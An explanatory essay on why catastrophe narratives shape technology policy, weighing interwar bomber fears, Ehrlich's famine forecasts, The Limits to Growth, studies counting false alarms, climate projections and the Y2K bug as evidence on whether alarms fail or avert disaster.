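# Why catastrophe narratives persist in technology governance, and what they cost

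## What is a catastrophe narrative, and how does it enter technology policy?

A catastrophe narrative is a public story in which a technology leads to disaster on a vast scale unless somebody acts. People have told such stories about bombing aircraft, nuclear power, population growth, genetic engineering, computing and artificial intelligence, and governments have based laws, agencies and treaties on several of them. Many of the disasters never happened. Some scholars see this as a sign of a persistent bias toward alarm. Others reply that people prevented some of the disasters, and that governments have also ignored sound warnings. Interwar Britain's fear of the bomber is a good first case because politicians stated the prediction plainly, officials planned around it, and a war then tested it.

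### The fear of the bomber

After 1918, some British writers on air power argued that the next war would open with a "knock-out blow". As *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes the theory, hundreds or thousands of bombers would strike London and other cities without warning, break civilian morale and force the government to surrender within days or weeks. Casualties might run into the millions. Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves brought the theory to a wide public in *The Times* in March 1922.

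Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving as Lord President of the Council, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, he reasoned that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or more, so the defenders of a single city would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, much of it perhaps in cloud. He said the only defence was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did. He closed by telling the young not to blame the old "when the next war comes, and European civilisation is wiped out ...".

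Baldwin had little faith in remedies, because he thought a desperate nation would use any weapon it had, whatever agreements it had signed. He considered abolishing air forces desirable, but airliners could carry bombs, so abolition would work only alongside some control of civil aviation. He wanted the air powers to investigate such control. The Spectator (1932) called the speech "a psychological triumph" and complained that its practical argument led nowhere.

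Around the time of the 1932 Geneva disarmament conference, internationalists proposed that states hand their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations and keep only light aircraft (Zaidi 2021, *Technological Internationalism*). The League would run its own air force and airline. Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, published a costed version in 1934. According to Holman, it called for a thousand aircraft at no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces, with bases in small countries so that no great power could seize them. The Labour Party included an international air police force in its 1935 manifesto, but no government ever created one.

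In a chapter called *Arithmetic of Stress*, Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social policy, compared pre-war forecasts with the outcome. One estimate had put the toll of a sixty-day attack at 600,000 dead and 1,200,000 injured. About 60,000 civilians died in Britain in the whole war. Germany fared far worse. The historian Richard Overy, whose figures appear in Times Higher Education's *The Bombing War*, counts 353,000 deaths from bombing there, and the official American survey in Air University's *Strategic Bombing Surveys* put the number of homeless at 7,500,000. Bombers did get through in great numbers and wrecked cities, but European civilisation survived. Neither side dropped gas on those cities, although Baldwin had expected the ban on it to be broken in war, as other conventions had been.

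### Prediction, conditional warning, scenario

Clement Attlee, who opened the same debate for Labour, also spoke of the end of civilisation. Hansard records him as saying that "unless air warfare is restrained, civilisation will be wiped out". The word "unless" makes this a conditional warning, whereas Baldwin's "as it will be" is a catastrophe prediction.

A catastrophe prediction states that a disaster will happen by some date, or gives it a probability. A dated prediction fails if the date passes without the disaster. Baldwin tied his prediction to the next war instead of a date, and that war began within seven years. Predictions that carry a probability are harder to prove wrong. Someone who gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance also gives a 90 per cent chance that it won't happen, so only a long run of such forecasts can show whether the forecaster is any good.

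A conditional warning has the form "if nobody does A, then D will follow". It is refuted only if nobody does A and D still does not follow. If people do A, the warning goes untested, and both its author and its critics can cite the absence of D as evidence that they were right. Attlee's warning came close to being tested. No treaty restrained the bombing of cities, and one night's raid on Hamburg in July 1943 killed more than 18,000 people, yet civilisation still existed in 1945. A defender of Attlee could reply that there was partial restraint, since stockpiled gas was not used against cities.

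Politicians mix the two forms. Baldwin offered a way out when he said that if the conscience of the young turned against the bombing aeroplane, "the thing will be done", and he followed it with his famous flat prediction within a sentence.

An illustrative scenario describes one way events might run, without claiming that they will. H.G. Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come* is the best known of the many written in the 1930s. L.E.O. Charlton, a retired air commodore, ended a 1937 book on air power with a fictional account of an international bomber force stopping an Italian attack on Egypt by destroying Italy's ports and dams. No event can refute such a scenario, but it does harm when its assumptions are bad and someone uses it as a forecast.

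British officials did that with the casualty figures. *The Expected Consequences*, an earlier chapter of Titmuss's history, traces them to their source. In 1924 the Air Staff took a rate of fifty casualties per ton of bombs from the German raids of 1917–18. As estimates of German striking power rose through the 1930s, departments multiplied the new tonnage by fifty. The estimate of 600,000 deaths came from a 1937 study of compensation, which assumed for its own purposes that an attack would last sixty days. At fifty casualties a ton, that total implies 36,000 tons of bombs in two months, about half of what Germany dropped on the United Kingdom in the entire war. By then most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the multiplier had come from. The Air Raid Precautions Department later raised it to seventy-two, based on reports of a few raids on Barcelona. According to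 *Arithmetic of Stress*, the true rate in large British cities in 1940–41 was between fifteen and twenty.

### Three routes into policy

A catastrophe narrative first affects which problems officials spend their time on. During the First World War, Londoners took shelter in the Underground in large numbers. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), a government history blog post, reports that concern about this led the government to set up a sub-committee on air-raid precautions in 1924. The sub-committee concluded that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect, and panic remained one of officials' main concerns for fifteen years. *The Expected Consequences* reports that London's police commissioner asked for some 17,000 regular troops to control the flight from the capital. It also reports that a committee of psychiatrists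 suggested in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, and that the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939.

The authorities gave much less thought to homelessness, and its scale surprised them. The bombs drove thirty-five people out of their homes for every civilian they killed. *Arithmetic of Stress* argues that material available before the war could have alerted the authorities to the problem. Titmuss blames the visions of slaughter and panic for hiding the "plain and humdrum problems" of keeping families and cities going.

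A narrative can also determine which options people consider reasonable. In Holman's account, conservatives mostly wanted an air force equal to the largest within range of Britain, the left mostly wanted disarmament, and internationalists wanted a League force, but all of them assumed that a nation could not defend itself against bombers. A newspaper quoted in Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019) repeated Baldwin's phrase in 1934 and concluded that Britain needed enough aircraft to retaliate. The fear was compatible with several policies, but it made some options seem unworkable. The Cabinet decided in April 1937 that insurance against air damage was impossible. Defence by fighters looked close to hopeless until engineers found a way to locate the bombers. British scientists first showed in 1935 that radio waves could detect an aircraft in flight, which undercut the arithmetic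 about cubic miles of cloud. When an MP asked in March 1936 whether improved defences had falsified the 1932 statement, Baldwin, by then prime minister again, said only that there had been "valuable progress", as Hansard's *Air Defence* records.

The last route is a binding rule. The Air Raid Precautions Act of 1937 required local authorities to draw up civil defence schemes, and the Home Secretary told the Commons that the bill's main purpose was to secure the country "against panic". Zaidi also finds the plans for an international air force reflected in Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, under which member states are to hold air contingents ready for joint enforcement. The article remains in the Charter, though the UN never formed an air force. After August 1945 the internationalists turned from aviation to atomic energy, and the Baruch Plan for its international control reached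 the United Nations in 1946.

### Precaution and the two kinds of error

Baldwin told the Commons that any government which failed to prepare for air attack "would have been guilty of criminal negligence". Environmental lawyers later named this instinct the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is modest. It covers threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures. Stronger versions reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe. Applied strictly, this requirement can block almost anything, because nobody can demonstrate the complete absence of harm.

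A government that must decide before the evidence is in can make two errors. It can act on a false alarm, a warning about a danger that later evidence shows was absent or far smaller than claimed. Or it can miss a warning, failing to act on a sound one until too late. British planners made both errors at once, acting on a false alarm about mass death and panic and missing a warning about homelessness. Unless the evidence improves, a government that guards harder against one error will make more of the other.

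The number of false alarms worth tolerating depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss that a measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. On average, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, acting is worthwhile at any probability above 1 per cent. A government that acted on a hundred separate threats of this kind, each with a 2 per cent chance of coming true, should expect about ninety-eight false alarms. It would spend 100 × *C* and prevent losses worth about 200 × *C*, even though nearly every measure would look foolish afterwards.

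A long list of false alarms is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the precautions were a mistake. But the calculation is easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined loss will justify any measure at any probability above zero. The 1930s show how an estimate can grow when nobody checks the multiplier. *C* also has to include the harm the precaution does, such as depriving people of the technology's benefits.

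Waiting for better evidence makes a technology harder to change, as the British philosopher David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Brin (2025) quotes him in *The Seldon Paradox*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about it. The dilemma partly explains why catastrophe narratives appeal to policymakers, because a vivid account of the future fills the gap in their knowledge when the technology is easiest to steer. Collingridge argued instead that, because forecasts are poor, decision-makers should prefer choices whose mistakes they can detect and reverse at low cost.

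### The argument over failed alarms

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made an influential case against precaution. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that societies become safer mainly by trial and error, so banning any trial not guaranteed safe in advance leaves them less safe. *But Is It True?* (1995) examined a series of environmental and health scares and found the evidence for most of them weak.

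Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, uses the term "technopanic" for a moral panic about a technology. In a moral panic, the media and the authorities treat a group or practice as a threat to society's values, out of proportion to the harm it does. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made that term familiar in 1972 with a study of how the British press and police reacted to youth gangs. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use Thierer's 2013 definition of a technopanic, "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies, and argue that extreme rhetoric leads policymakers to adopt rules strict enough to stop useful innovation. They grant that the technologies can do real harm. The term fits the interwar case badly, because the people who expected the knock-out blow included the Air Staff, the Cabinet and London's leading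 psychiatrists, who believed in it for more than a decade and had calculations to support it.

John Mueller, a political scientist who has long written about exaggerated threats, examines how alarmism moves to a new object each time an old one fades. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) traces this pattern from the aftermath of the First World War through predictions of nuclear war to terrorism and AI. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an opinion essay published in Palladium the same year, tells a similar story and adds that the Second World War was destructive enough for the pessimists to feel vindicated, even though the predicted end had not come. Both accounts contain errors, so lists like these need checking. Mueller attributes Baldwin's 1932 sentence about the bomber to "the British prime minister", an office Baldwin did not hold that year,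 and ties it to chemical weapons. The Palladium essay makes Attlee prime minister thirteen years early. Neither error makes the prediction right, but a charge of serial failure depends on what people actually said, including whether their warnings were conditional.

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* rejects the charge against catastrophe narratives and treats delay as the harmful habit. The European Environment Agency published it in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013, made up largely of histories of hazards that governments were slow to act on. Asbestos is the standard example. A British factory inspector reported the harm in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999.

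Researchers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, have a more abstract objection. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord point out that nobody can learn about extinction by trial and error. The historical record could not contain a correct prediction of extinction, because no one would be left to record it. Survivors would therefore see only failed predictions, whether the danger had been large or small. This argument is sound, but it applies only to disasters that leave no observers. Groves and the planners in Whitehall forecast a catastrophe that many people would survive, and we can count how often forecasts of that kind came true.

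## How poor is the record of catastrophe predictions?

Critics of alarmism usually begin with *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford University biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich opened the book by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" despite any crash programme, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Anyone can check this prediction, because Ehrlich gave a date and a number and attached no conditions.

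### The famines of the 1970s

Ehrlich reasoned from doubling times. A population that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years. The world's population was then doubling about every 37 years, and the populations of many poor countries every 20 to 25. Such a country has to double its food supply in the same time just to keep food per person at the same inadequate level. Ehrlich believed that food production in poor countries had been falling behind since about 1958, and that the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966 had wiped out a decade of gains. India was his main example. He quoted an expert who could not see how the country would feed another 200 million people by 1980, and he doubted that it would ever feed itself. He knew about the new varieties of wheat and rice but thought it too early to judge them.

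He also included three scenarios, which he called possibilities and not predictions, so it would be unfair to score them as forecasts. But he added that they described the kinds of disaster that would occur. In one, a nuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. Even in the scenario he offered as cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve.

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) lists famines since 1870 that killed 100,000 people or more. The famines it dates to the 1970s killed about 3.3 million. Including Biafra, where a blockade during Nigeria's civil war led to 1.75 million deaths in 1969–70, brings the total to about 5 million. Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so even his lowest figure was about forty times too high. Extending his deadline through the 1980s adds only about 1.6 million deaths. These estimates are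 rough, and Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) notes that the compilers regard their work as more a catalogue than a strict dataset, but no plausible error could close a gap this large.

Famine deaths also fell over the long run. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed an estimated 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Mass famine was plausible in 1968, since one in China had killed some 30 million people less than a decade earlier. But government policy caused that famine, and it also caused many of the famine deaths of the 1970s. The Khmer Rouge starved about 1.2 million Cambodians. Another 1.5 million people died in Bangladesh in 1974, where, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013), food per person had not fallen significantly. One explanation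 is that floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then raised prices beyond what the poor could afford. Those two famines account for four-fifths of the decade's famine deaths, and neither fits Ehrlich's account of a population outgrowing what its farms could produce.

Ehrlich was nearly right about population. World population doubled in a little over forty years, and India added most of the 200 million by 1980. But he was wrong about food. Supply per person rose in every region as populations grew, according to Our World in Data. A severe drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, and researchers still disagree about whether it increased deaths. The world death rate fell from 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in the late 1980s, according to an encyclopaedia article on *The Population Bomb*.

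The same article reports that Ehrlich estimated in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. His estimate reasonably includes chronic hunger as well as famine, but it is still far below the prediction. It averages five to seven million deaths a year over four decades. The book itself put starvation deaths at a minimum of 3.5 million a year in 1968, and the predicted hundreds of millions in one decade would have meant at least 20 million a year.

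*Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) credits the better outcome mostly to the Green Revolution, a campaign by governments and research institutes to bring high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and machinery to poor countries. Ehrlich had ruled out such a rescue, at least for the 1970s. If he had written that famine would follow unless farmers adopted the new seeds, his warning would have been conditional and harder to judge.

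### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich's other famous failure was a bet on resource prices. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that he expected a growing population to use up the planet's resources and push their prices up. The economist Julian Simon thought people would find new supplies and substitutes faster than they used up the old ones, and in 1980 he invited Ehrlich to choose any resources he liked. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, wrote in a column that Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

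Marketplace (2025) reports that the world gained 800 million people over the decade and that the prices of all five metals fell. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Many writers have treated Ehrlich's lost bet as proof that scarcity is not a problem. To test that reading, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, calculated how the same ten-year bet would have turned out from every starting year between 1900 and 1998. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of these 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. The year he picked was one of his fifteen worst, and his best window would have been 1998 to 2008.

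This finding is weaker than it looks because neighbouring windows share nine years of prices, so the 99 bets contain only about ten independent ones. Kiel and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison that used separate decades, in which Simon won five of the ten by large margins and won the century as a whole. Economic historians usually address this problem with a longer series, which here favours neither man. Marketplace reports that Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at Oxford, followed the five metals from 1900 and found that their prices had not changed much, although the economy had changed enormously.

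Simon's defenders prefer to measure prices in working time. *Luck or insight*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, calculates that the basket has become 1.75 per cent more abundant each year since 1900, meaning that people work fewer hours to buy it. HumanProgress, a project that promotes the same view, describes the method, which covers 110 ten-year windows. But pay rises for many reasons unrelated to mining, so this shows that people can afford more metal but is weaker evidence of how much is left. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, doubts that prices could settle the matter at all, because they show how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how much of it remains. Ehrlich's loss of a bet on one decade's metal prices is a much smaller failure than his being wrong about the famines.

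### What *The Limits to Growth* predicted

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a different kind of claim from Ehrlich's book, though critics often group the two together and Kovarik writes that it echoed Ehrlich's warnings. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group of industrialists, officials and scientists. They built a computer model called World3, which linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources, and ran it to 2100 under a dozen sets of assumptions.

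In the "standard run" of *The Limits to Growth*, which assumed no major change in policy, growth continues into the early twenty-first century. Industry then has to spend more and more of its capital on extracting poorer ores, leaving less to replace its machinery, and output falls. Farms that depend on industrial fertiliser produce less food, and population declines some decades later. With the model's resources doubled, pollution caused the collapse instead. Other runs, with early limits on population and industrial growth, reached a stable state.

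*The Limits to Growth* (1972) concluded that if existing trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, and that a sudden decline would probably follow. The warning was conditional, and the book said that people could still change the trends. It also said that its curves showed general tendencies, not values for particular years. It did not predict a collapse by 2000, though people sometimes say it did.

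The belief that *The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted the world would soon run out of resources comes largely from one table. The table showed how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially, which was 9 years for gold and 20 for oil. Critics quote those numbers as failed predictions, but the book presented them as an illustration and included another column that assumed reserves five times as large, which gave 29 years for gold and 50 for oil. Those periods have now passed too, and the world still has both. Such calculations treat reserves as fixed, although companies keep looking for more, and assume that consumption will grow at the same rate whatever the price.

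A group at the University of Sussex made a related objection to the whole model in 1973, arguing that the collapse could be postponed indefinitely if technology for finding resources and controlling pollution also improved by a steady percentage each year. The model's forecast therefore depended on a judgement about technology that the modellers had to make themselves.

*The Limits to Growth* has matched later data better than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, found that the figures for 1970 to 2000 followed the book's standard run fairly closely. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, used later data and found the best fit with two other scenarios, one with more resources that ends in a collapse from pollution and one with rapid technological progress that ends in a milder decline. The scenario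 in which the world stabilizes fitted worst. But the main scenarios look much alike until about 2020, and all of them have growth up to that point. The book belongs among the open cases because the fit so far confirms only that the world kept growing, and cannot yet show whether a collapse comes next.

### Thirty-one health alarms

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong, because people remember them for having failed. A fairer method is to check a list of warnings that someone compiled before the answers were known. The sociologist Allan Mazur did this with 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. Science had settled many of the disputes by the time Mazur returned to them. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review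 of his book in Resources.

Mazur then looked for signs that people could have used at the time to tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings proved true more often when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more likely to be true when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or their sources had promoted heavily proved true about as often as the rest.

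These tendencies come from a small sample, and the most influential warning of the period goes against both. Rachel Carson, who alerted the public to the dangers of the insecticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen. Her readers already had other scares in mind, including a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Both facts would have counted against her warning under a strict application of Mazur's pattern.

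### Eighty-eight accusations

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) made the other systematic count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which critics claimed that a government had regulated something harmless, and found 88. Hansen and Tickner described the study again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*.

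A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk was absent. That phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it begins at 67 per cent. Each case was checked against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then the journals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
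|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

All four surviving cases were American. In 1976 President Ford ordered a vaccine for the whole population against a swine flu that never spread, and the vaccination programme harmed some people. In 1977 the authorities required a warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in humans. For about twenty years regulators approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs and insects in food, although the evidence came to show that such food was safe.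 In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, ruined another harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than in 1970.

### Why the two counts do not conflict

Mazur found that 42 per cent of a set of alarms were false. Hansen and Tickner instead reviewed complaints about alarms and found fewer than 5 per cent of them justified, so the two percentages measure different things. Most of the complaints came from a few books, including Wildavsky's *But Is It True?* and Mazur's own. Neither study sampled precautionary regulations in general, so we can't use either to estimate what share of those regulations were mistakes.

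The tests differed as well. Mazur counted a baseless scare as a false alarm even if it led to no regulation, but Hansen and Tickner did not count a scare as a false positive if it led to no regulation or if scientists still disputed it. The difference shows in the few cases that connect the two studies. Hansen and Tickner rejected as false positives all seven entries attributed to Mazur in the list of 88. They classed two as real risks and two as alarms without regulation, and gave each of the other three a different verdict, including "unresolved" for the cranberry scare. Of the seven entries attributed to Wildavsky, they judged five to be real risks, including acid rain, DDT and global warming.

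### Is the definition fair?

It is reasonable for a study of over-regulation to count only false alarms that led to an official measure, but this makes the result less useful for judging how often the public is frightened for nothing. For example, the MMR vaccine scare began with a study of twelve children, which large studies later contradicted. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, but the scare is excluded because no government banned the vaccine.

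The authors also applied this condition unevenly. They said the long American halt in building nuclear plants could be dismissed solely because it was only a de facto moratorium. Yet they counted the years without approvals for food irradiation, which were mostly a failure to act, and the extra corn, which was hardly a restriction.

Hansen and Tickner's treatment of disputed evidence does more to lower their total of false positives. It is very hard to show that something is harmless, and they themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Under such a standard, a groundless suspicion can stay unresolved for decades, and the regulator escapes blame in the meantime. Some of the 32 unresolved cases have since become clearer. Ken Karipidis and colleagues (2024), in a review for the World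 Health Organization, found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Where governments had issued only advice, however, this finding would move the case to the row for alarms without regulation rather than add a fifth false positive.

Hansen and colleagues were less demanding about what made a risk real. Acid rain qualified because it had damaged some sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir at high altitude, although critics had argued that the threat was small, not that it was zero. They also counted the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though the US Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally recognised as safe. The study set out to examine two complaints, that governments regulate dangers that do not exist and that they over-regulate minor ones. Its definition of a real risk tests only the first, since a ruinously expensive rule against a tiny but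 real hazard would pass.

Leaving out the 32 unresolved cases raises the share of false positives from 4 in 88 to 4 in 56, or 7 per cent. Counting all eleven alarms without regulation as false too would raise it to 15 in 56, a little over a quarter. That is too generous to the critics, since one of the eleven concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Even on that count, most of the critics' resolved examples were not false alarms. The paper acknowledges that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and it includes the whole list so that they can try.

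Their broader conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings does not follow from the count. They had no comparable sample of missed warnings, because *Late Lessons* selected its histories for being missed warnings.

### Projections that did well

Climate science has produced worrying projections that can be checked against each year's temperatures. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

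A climate projection combines physics with a guess about how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so it can be wrong even when the physics is right. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of "forcing", which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They found that 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations on that test. The best-known projection from 1988, by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues, predicted about 50% more warming than occurred, mainly because it assumed that more methane and chlorofluorocarbons would enter the atmosphere than did. Its estimate of how strongly the climate responds to a given forcing held up well.

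This method partly solves the problem that a conditional warning goes untested when people change course. If the warning rests on a measurable relationship, such as the one between forcing and temperature, researchers can test that relationship under the conditions that did occur. Ehrlich's forecast had no such relationship that could still hold if its assumption about farming was wrong.

According to Meadows, James Hansen also won a bet, collecting $100 from the sceptic Hugh Ellsaesser after 1990 set a temperature record on all three measures. One hot year is as weak a test as one decade of metal prices. The 17 projections are much better evidence, but only about temperature. None of them covered how many people would die or whether societies would collapse, and a forecaster can be right about warming but wrong about its effects on people.

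### The missing count

Neither Mazur nor Hansen and Tickner included predictions that civilisation would collapse. Mazur's cases were alarms about health. Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 includes global warming and the loss of the ozone layer, but as hazards for governments to regulate, alongside hair dye and electric blankets. Rates from either study are weak evidence about forecasts like Baldwin's or Ehrlich's, which concern whole societies and depend on how millions of people respond.

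Civilisation has not collapsed, so every flat prediction that it would do so by a date now past was wrong. This does not show how many such predictions were made, and it leaves out conditional warnings and forecasts that gave only a probability. Mazur could calculate a rate because Lawless had listed his 31 cases while many of them were still in dispute. A count of collapse predictions would need a similar list, with the exact wording and deadline of each, chosen without regard to how famous its failure became.

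## When a predicted disaster does not come, was it averted or never likely?

Even a complete list of failed predictions would mix false alarms with averted disasters, because in both cases nothing terrible happens. The American sociologist Robert Merton explained in 1936 how a prediction can cause its own failure. Once it is public, people who believe it may act in ways that make it untrue. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate in fewer hands while workers grew poorer. Socialists who believed it encouraged workers to organise, and the unions slowed the trend.

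Merton called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy", and the usual term now is "self-defeating prophecy". He later described the more famous opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, where a sound bank collapses because depositors hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, no one can observe whether the disaster would otherwise have happened. People who raised a false alarm can therefore also claim that their warning worked. Ehrlich's defenders can say that the Green Revolution prevented the famines he predicted, and supporters of the early safety rules for recombinant DNA (spliced genes) can say that the rules prevented an epidemic.

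Three tests help distinguish a disaster that was averted from one that was never likely. The first is to compare places that acted on the warning with places that did not. If neither suffered the disaster, the danger was probably small, provided that both faced the same risk and that neither protected the other. The second is to check whether experiments or measurements have independently confirmed the causal mechanism. This test is better for establishing that a danger exists than for measuring it, because a real mechanism may still be too weak to cause a disaster. The third is to look for partial failures. Precautions are rarely complete, so if the danger was real, some of the harm should appear where people acted late or not at all.

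### The year 2000 bug

To save expensive memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so in 2000 many programs would read "00" as 1900. By the mid-1990s people were worried about chips in lifts, vehicles and air navigation systems as well as office computers. The Australian economist John Quiggin publicly doubted the danger before 2000. His later paper, *The Y2K scare* (2005), describes forecasts that ranged from severe economic damage to "The End of The World As We Know It".

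Governments and companies worldwide spent around US$300 billion on checking and replacing their systems, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Quiggin cites a figure as high as US$500 billion. The official estimate for Australia was A$12 billion. Quiggin suspects this is too high, because the federal government was more thorough than most organisations and its own programme cost only about A$544 million.

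Very little broke. In Australia and New Zealand, the most serious fault reported in the first hours was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that went out of service for a few days. A more harmful fault emerged later in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

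Quiggin's main argument compares those who prepared thoroughly for the Y2K bug with those who did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most campaigners thought even those repairs inadequate. Eastern Europe and poorer countries did almost nothing. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. None of these countries suffered serious failures, and neither did the many small firms and schools that had made no preparations. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted. He argues that for nearly all systems it would have been enough to "fix on failure", or repair a program when it went wrong.

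Defenders of the Y2K work reply that the unprepared places either had less to repair or benefited from repairs made elsewhere. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), written for finance directors two months after the date, points out that large companies in Italy and Spain did prepare, though their governments were less active in public. The countries that started early paid more and then helped the others. Small firms had simpler problems and could write invoices by hand while somebody fixed the software. Suppliers also sent corrected versions of standard programs to all their customers, including those who had never worried about the date.

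Quiggin answers two of these replies. He accepts that very poor countries had few computers that could fail, but calls the same excuse absurd for Italy, and adds that less advanced countries should have suffered more if old code was the problem. He also doubts that Italy could have relied on other countries' efforts, because the standard account of the bug held that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. This second answer is only partly convincing, because a supplier could correct a standard accounting package for every country at once, though not a program that a bank had written for itself. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the fear about individual devices, which nobody in Italy had checked in large numbers, and weaker evidence about the large custom-built systems that big companies everywhere had repaired.

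The year before the deadline was a useful trial because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems met the new date early. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, and Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was therefore zero, even with no further repairs. But when no events occur, statisticians can usually rule out only an expected number above about three. If Gartner's share was right and the failures were independent, the lack of failures in 1999 was compatible with up to 3 × 65/35, or between five and six, expected critical failures in 2000. Repairs made before 1999 also helped to prevent failures that year. Even so, a handful of critical failures in 2000 would have been far less serious than the predicted disaster.

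Engineers could confirm the basic mechanism of the Year 2000 fault by setting a test machine's clock forward. Over 70 per cent of companies surveyed before the deadline said they had already encountered the fault, according to a report by the US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion that Quiggin quotes. The public had noticed almost none of these failures. The Council took this as a sign that companies could easily fix most problems without inconveniencing anyone, and Quiggin argues for waiting on the same grounds.

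Nobody confirmed the mechanism behind the worst Y2K forecasts, in which chips all over the world would fail together and bring down one system after another. Quiggin argues that there was reason to doubt it at the time, because a device that needed the correct date to work would also have failed whenever someone changed its battery, since losing power resets the date. Designers therefore had to avoid such dependence long before 2000.

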